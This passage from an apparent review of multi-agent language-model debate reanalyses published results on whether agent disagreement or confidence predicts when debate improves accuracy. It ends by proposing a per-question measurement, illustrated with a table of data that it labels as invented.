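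*ARMOR-MAD* (Niu and Zhang, 2026) tested such a rule with a panel of GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Plus on 200 questions from each of four collections. The system skipped the debate if the first answers agreed, and otherwise the agents debated for up to three rounds. The paper describes the rule as requiring two matching answers out of three, but it sets the threshold at 0.67, slightly above two thirds. Taken literally, that requires all three to match, which would explain why the system debated 83% of the hardest mathematics problems.

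They also give the accuracy of a plain vote among the three models. If that vote used the same first answers, we can work out its accuracy on the questions that went to debate.

| | Agreed questions | Right | Disputed questions | Right by vote | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 34 | 31 | 166 | 70 | 100 |
| GSM8K | 179 | 178 | 21 | 8 | 15 |
| MMLU | 150 | 143 | 50 | 32 | 37 |
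| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 81 | 78 | 119 | 65 | 85 |
| Total | 444 | 430 | 356 | 175 | 237 |

Disagreement predicted errors very well here, since the vote was wrong on 51% of the disputed questions and 3% of the agreed ones. Debate also answered 62 more of the disputed questions correctly than the vote did. We would expect this gain if early disagreement predicts which answers debate corrects, but agents might have improved as much by reconsidering their answers alone. Niu and Zhang limited each reply to 1,024 tokens, and a solution to a hard mathematics problem can easily exceed that, so some agents may have needed only another attempt.

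Debating every question with the same three models was 2 to 7.5 points less accurate than Niu and Zhang's system on all four collections. Debate may corrupt answers on which the agents already agree, but misread answers could explain much of the difference on GSM8K. When Niu and Zhang removed the fixed format for final answers from their system, its GSM8K score fell from 96.5% to 89.5%, almost the same as the 89.0% for debating every question.

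Skipping debate on the agreed questions sacrificed little accuracy here, because only 14 of the 444 agreed answers were wrong, but it could sacrifice more elsewhere. In the logic puzzles of Wu and colleagues, agents seldom overturned a wrong consensus, but these reversals contributed more to final accuracy than any other kind of change.

### Debating only uncertain answers

Confidence can be measured from one agent's answer, without the several answers needed to measure disagreement. In *Debate Only When Necessary*, Eo, Moon and colleagues (2025) average the probabilities a model gave to the tokens of its first answer and start a debate only if the average is below a threshold. When they can't get a model's probabilities, they ask it to state its confidence. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* also uses token probabilities to decide when one agent should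 call in others.

Letting confidence decide whether agents debate saves a lot of computation, but there is little evidence that it picks the right questions. With Llama 3.1 8B on 229 questions, accuracy was 70.7% whether the agents never debated or always did, and 71.2% when confidence decided, a gain of one question. When Eo and colleagues added their rule to ordinary debates between larger models, accuracy rose from 80.4% to 83.4% with Llama 3.3 70B and fell from 79.9% to 79.5% with Qwen2.5 72B.

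They also report that, with Llama 3.3 70B, 87% of changed answers were corrections under their method, compared with 40% in ordinary debate. But in a panel of different models, the share was lower under their method (53%) than in ordinary debate (69%). Their method also shows agents how confident their peers are, so these figures don't isolate the effect of choosing the questions.

Fan, Yoon and Ji (2025), in *iMAD*, wanted to identify the errors that a debate can correct. They found confidence a poor guide because Gemini 2.0 Flash was often very confident in wrong answers. In their method, one agent answers a question and then argues for an alternative. A small neural network uses 41 features of the text, such as hedging words and readability, to decide whether to start a debate. Its training labels recorded only whether each answer was right, so it was trained to detect wrong answers rather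 than to predict which of them a debate would correct.

The network seems to have produced a forecast anyway. Fan and colleagues ran a debate on every question, so we can compare the questions that the network would have debated with those it would have skipped.

| | Errors that debate corrected, chosen questions | Errors that debate corrected, skipped questions | Net gain per 100 chosen questions | Net gain per 100 skipped questions |
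|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical exams) | 88% | 31% | 40 | 0 |
| MMLU | 87% | 38% | 31 | 0 |
| GSM8K | 86% | 30% | 62 | −11 |

One study used hesitation in one agent's text to choose which questions to debate. On three sets of questions about images, debate corrected 91% to 100% of the errors on the chosen questions and 25% to 28% of those on the skipped ones. This is the best evidence here that a signal available before a debate can predict its effect, but the study didn't test disagreement between agents.

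It also had no condition in which agents tried again without seeing their peers' answers, and some of the errors may have needed only another attempt. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 71.3% on GSM8K with replies limited to 512 tokens, while GPT-4o-mini scored 92% working alone in Niu and Zhang's tests with twice the limit. The network might well rate an answer cut short by the limit as uncertain, and a fresh attempt could correct that answer even if the agent hadn't read anyone else's solution.

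### Signs of a failed debate

*The Value of Variance* measures uncertainty at three levels in five-round debates among five models. The within-agent measure is how often agents changed their answers. The between-agent measure is the share of agent pairs whose answers differed, averaged over all rounds. The panel-level measure combines the entropy of the answers, whether any agent still dissented at the end, and how often removing one agent would change the vote.

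All three measures were higher when the final answer was wrong. On GSM8K, the panel measure averaged 0.67 for wrong answers and 0.09 for right ones. In tests with Qwen on three collections, the correlation between pairwise disagreement and accuracy ranged from −0.65 to −0.71. These are strong signs of a wrong answer, but an engineer can't use them to decide whether to hold the debate because they include its later rounds.

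A "failed" debate in this study is also one whose final answer is wrong, even if the answer was equally wrong at the start. The measures don't distinguish a complete success from a complete failure. Suppose three of five agents start with the same wrong answer, the other two are right, and everyone gives the right answer from the first exchange onwards. In a second debate, three agents start with the right answer and two share a wrong one, and everyone moves to the wrong answer in the first exchange. Every measure is the same in both debates: 60% of the agents change their answers, pairwise disagreement averages 0.1 over the six rounds (0.6 at the start and zero afterwards), and nobody dissents at the end.

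The researchers then trained the models with rewards for lower uncertainty and for right answers, which raised accuracy on GSM8K from 68.4% to 92.3%. Removing the reward for agreement between agents lowered accuracy the least, by 4.1 points, compared with 5.8 points for the reward for stable answers within agents and 7.5 points for the panel measure reward.

### Counting different first answers

*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* comes closest to testing this prediction directly. Five copies of a small model debated 26,624 questions, and the researchers measured the correlation between the number of different first answers and the gain from debate. It was 0.070 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.019 for Llama 3.1 8B, so the number of different first answers accounted for about 0.5% and 0.04% of the variation in the gain. With so many questions, even correlations this small are unlikely to be due to chance,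 but they are almost useless for choosing which questions to debate.

The paper's text describes this as a correlation with final accuracy, but its table describes it as a correlation with the gain from debate. The table's version is more plausible, because first answers varied more on harder collections, where final accuracy would tend to be lower. The true relationship may also be stronger than reported, because one debate per question gives a very noisy estimate of how much debate helps, and noise pulls a correlation towards zero.

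When the debaters are copies of one model, their early disagreement comes from variation in that model's own answers. If this disagreement did predict the gain from debate, that would be evidence that debate reduces the uncertainty that Qiao and colleagues call aleatoric.

The researchers also created variety deliberately by drawing ten answers and starting the debate with the five that differed most. For Qwen, the share of questions with at least one right first answer rose from 79% to 91%, but accuracy after debate, averaged over eight test sets, rose only from 69.1% to 73.8%. For Llama, the share rose from 74% to 90% and accuracy from 66.5% to 69.0%. Many debates that included a right first answer still ended with a wrong one.

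### Who has the right answer, and who recognises it

Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk*, studied what else determines the outcome. Their mixed panels had two copies of one model (the receivers) and one agent running a different model (the peer). They measured how much the receivers' accuracy changed in the first exchange and subtracted the change in a panel of three receivers. They also measured *reception*, how often a receiver that started wrong became right when the peer had started right.

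Three pairs of models took part in both arrangements, with each model serving once as the receiver and once as the peer.

| Receiver | Peer | Receiver's accuracy alone | Peer's accuracy alone | Reception | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 3 12B | 58.7% | 67.8% | 62% | 7.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5 7B | 67.8% | 58.1% | 15% | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | 87.1% | 91.9% | 79% | 3.6 |
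| Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | 91.9% | 87.1% | 37% | 0.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.9% | 79.4% | 83% | 4.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4.1 | 79.4% | 75.9% | 33% | −0.1 |

The agents ran at temperature zero, so when the two models give different answers, the panel's disagreement is 0.92 bits whichever model has two seats. Swapping the seats leaves disagreement about the same, but in each pair the seat arrangement largely determines whether the receivers gain anything. The amount of disagreement is therefore not enough to distinguish the two arrangements.

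Over nine combinations of models and tasks, the gain was close to the peer's advantage in accuracy multiplied by reception, with negative advantages counted as zero. This product accounted for 99.5% of the variation in gains, compared with 77.6% for the advantage alone. Part of the fit is automatic, as Nilayam and colleagues acknowledge, because reception is calculated from many of the same corrections that make up the gain. A fairer test used two other peers for Qwen and applied the reception measured on one to the other. The formula predicted gains of 6.6 and 15.1 points, and the actual gains were 7.9 and 16.9.

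High reception doesn't help much if the peer is weaker. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts, Gemma's peer was almost 11 points less accurate than Gemma. Reception was 62.5%, but the gain was only 1.2 points. The peer raised the share of wrong answers that Gemma corrected by 9.7 points, but it also raised the share of right answers that Gemma corrupted by 9.3 points.

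Nilayam and colleagues also tried to get the benefits of variety from a single model by giving three copies of Gemma different prompts and temperatures. At least one copy's first answer was right on 70.0% of problems, up from 67.8% with identical copies. But the majority answer during the debate was right on at most 63.7% of problems, compared with 67.9% for the identical copies.

The peer's advantage and the receiver's reception are averages over many questions, and measuring them requires an answer key. An engineer who has measured them also knows which model is stronger, and may do better to ask only that model. Where the peer was stronger, a five-round debate used 41 to 87 times as many tokens as one call to the peer. Even in the best round, the majority answer beat that single call in only three of nine cases.

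Agents sometimes hardly change their answers in response to disagreement. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), agents ended with their original choice 92% to 97% of the time. When the researchers told one agent to oppose whatever it read, 76% of the replies to it expressed disagreement, up from 26% in ordinary debates. But the probability the replying agents gave their own answer fell by only 2.5 percentage points with one model and 3.9 with another.

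### Telling agents how confident their peers are

Disagreement doesn't indicate which agent should change its answer, but confidence might, if agents are more confident when they are right. Eo and colleagues included each agent's confidence in its messages. Removing the confidence information lowered accuracy from 71.2% to 68.1%, a difference of seven questions out of 229.

*DebUnc* (Yoffe, Amayuelas and Wang, 2025) compared two ways of passing on each agent's confidence to the others. It estimated confidence with measures such as the entropy of an agent's token probabilities. The first method wrote the confidence into the prompt. The second adjusted the receiving agent's attention, the part of a language model that controls how much each earlier token influences the next one, so that messages from confident agents carried more weight. With Mistral 7B and the entropy measure, average accuracy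 over five tests was 53% for ordinary debate, 54% with confidence in the prompt, and 55% with attention adjusted for all agents. The margins of error were 1 to 2 points, so the improvement is small and uncertain.

Yoffe and colleagues also simulated a perfect measure of confidence and found that debates improve as the measure becomes more reliable. A perfect measure would amount to an answer key, so this shows that agents can use a good signal if they have one, but not how an engineer could get one.

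*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* tries to provide a better signal by training agents with rewards for right answers and for stating confidence that matches their accuracy. With this training, Qwen averaged 74.2% after debate, compared with 69.1% for ordinary debate and 72.6% for a vote among five first answers. Some of the gain came from rewarding right answers. When both versions started from deliberately varied answers, agents trained with the confidence reward averaged 75.1% and agents trained without it averaged 73.1%.

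At one stage in training, the agents stopped discussing their peers' reasoning and wrote only a final answer. The researchers responded by rewarding phrases such as "I agree" and "convinced", but an agent can write these without considering its peers' reasoning.

### A direct measurement

To test the forecast properly, researchers would need to know how much a debate adds on each question beyond what the agents could achieve alone. They could measure this as follows:

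1. Collect first answers from the panel and calculate the disagreement.
2. Starting from those answers, run a debate. Separately, run a no-peer second look with the same total number of tokens.
3. Repeat both many times with fresh first answers.
4. In each condition, count the corrections and corruptions of the majority answer.

If $C$ is the number of corrections and $K$ the number of corruptions in $n$ repetitions, the benefit of debate on question $q$ is

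$$G(q)=\frac{(C_{\text{debate}}-K_{\text{debate}})-(C_{\text{alone}}-K_{\text{alone}})}{n}.$$

Bickford Smith and colleagues define reducible uncertainty as an expected fall in loss. $G$ estimates this fall, but it uses an answer key instead of the agents' own beliefs and measures the fall relative to a second look. The forecast holds if $G$ tends to be higher for questions with more disagreement.

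The example in the table uses invented counts for four questions, each with 20 debates and 20 second looks by a panel of three different models.

| Question (invented data) | Disagreement (bits) | First vote wrong | Debate: corrections, corruptions | Second look: corrections, corruptions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 6 | 5, 0 | 1, 0 | +4 |
| C | 0.5 | 10 | 7, 1 | 7, 1 | 0 |
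| D | 0.8 | 14 | 2, 4 | 1, 1 | −2 |

In this example, disagreement ranks the questions in exactly the order of their error rates, but it tends to be higher where debate gains less over second looks. Its rank correlation with that gain is −0.63, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. An engineer who could debate only two questions and chose the most disputed ones, C and D, would get 2 fewer right answers than from second looks, while debating A and B would give 4 more.

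Question C had the largest net gain from debate, 6, but the agents gained just as much from a second look on their own. Debate gained less in total on question B, though most of that gain depended on the messages. Without the second look for comparison, question C would seem to benefit most from debate.

Twenty repetitions are too few to judge a single question. If the debates and second looks vary independently, the difference of +4 for question B has a standard error of about 2. Researchers would need either many more repetitions or hundreds of questions, which they could group by disagreement before averaging.

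No published study appears to have made this measurement. *The Cost of Consensus* compares debate with agents reconsidering alone, but only across whole collections of questions, not for each question. Nilayam and colleagues subtract the change in a panel of copies, but those copies still read one another's messages. Fan and colleagues have a debate result for every question, and would only need to add the first answers of several agents and the results of reconsidering alone. The same data would also show whether the spread within each agent's answers predicts the benefit of debate better than the disagreement between agents, because researchers can calculate both from the first answers.
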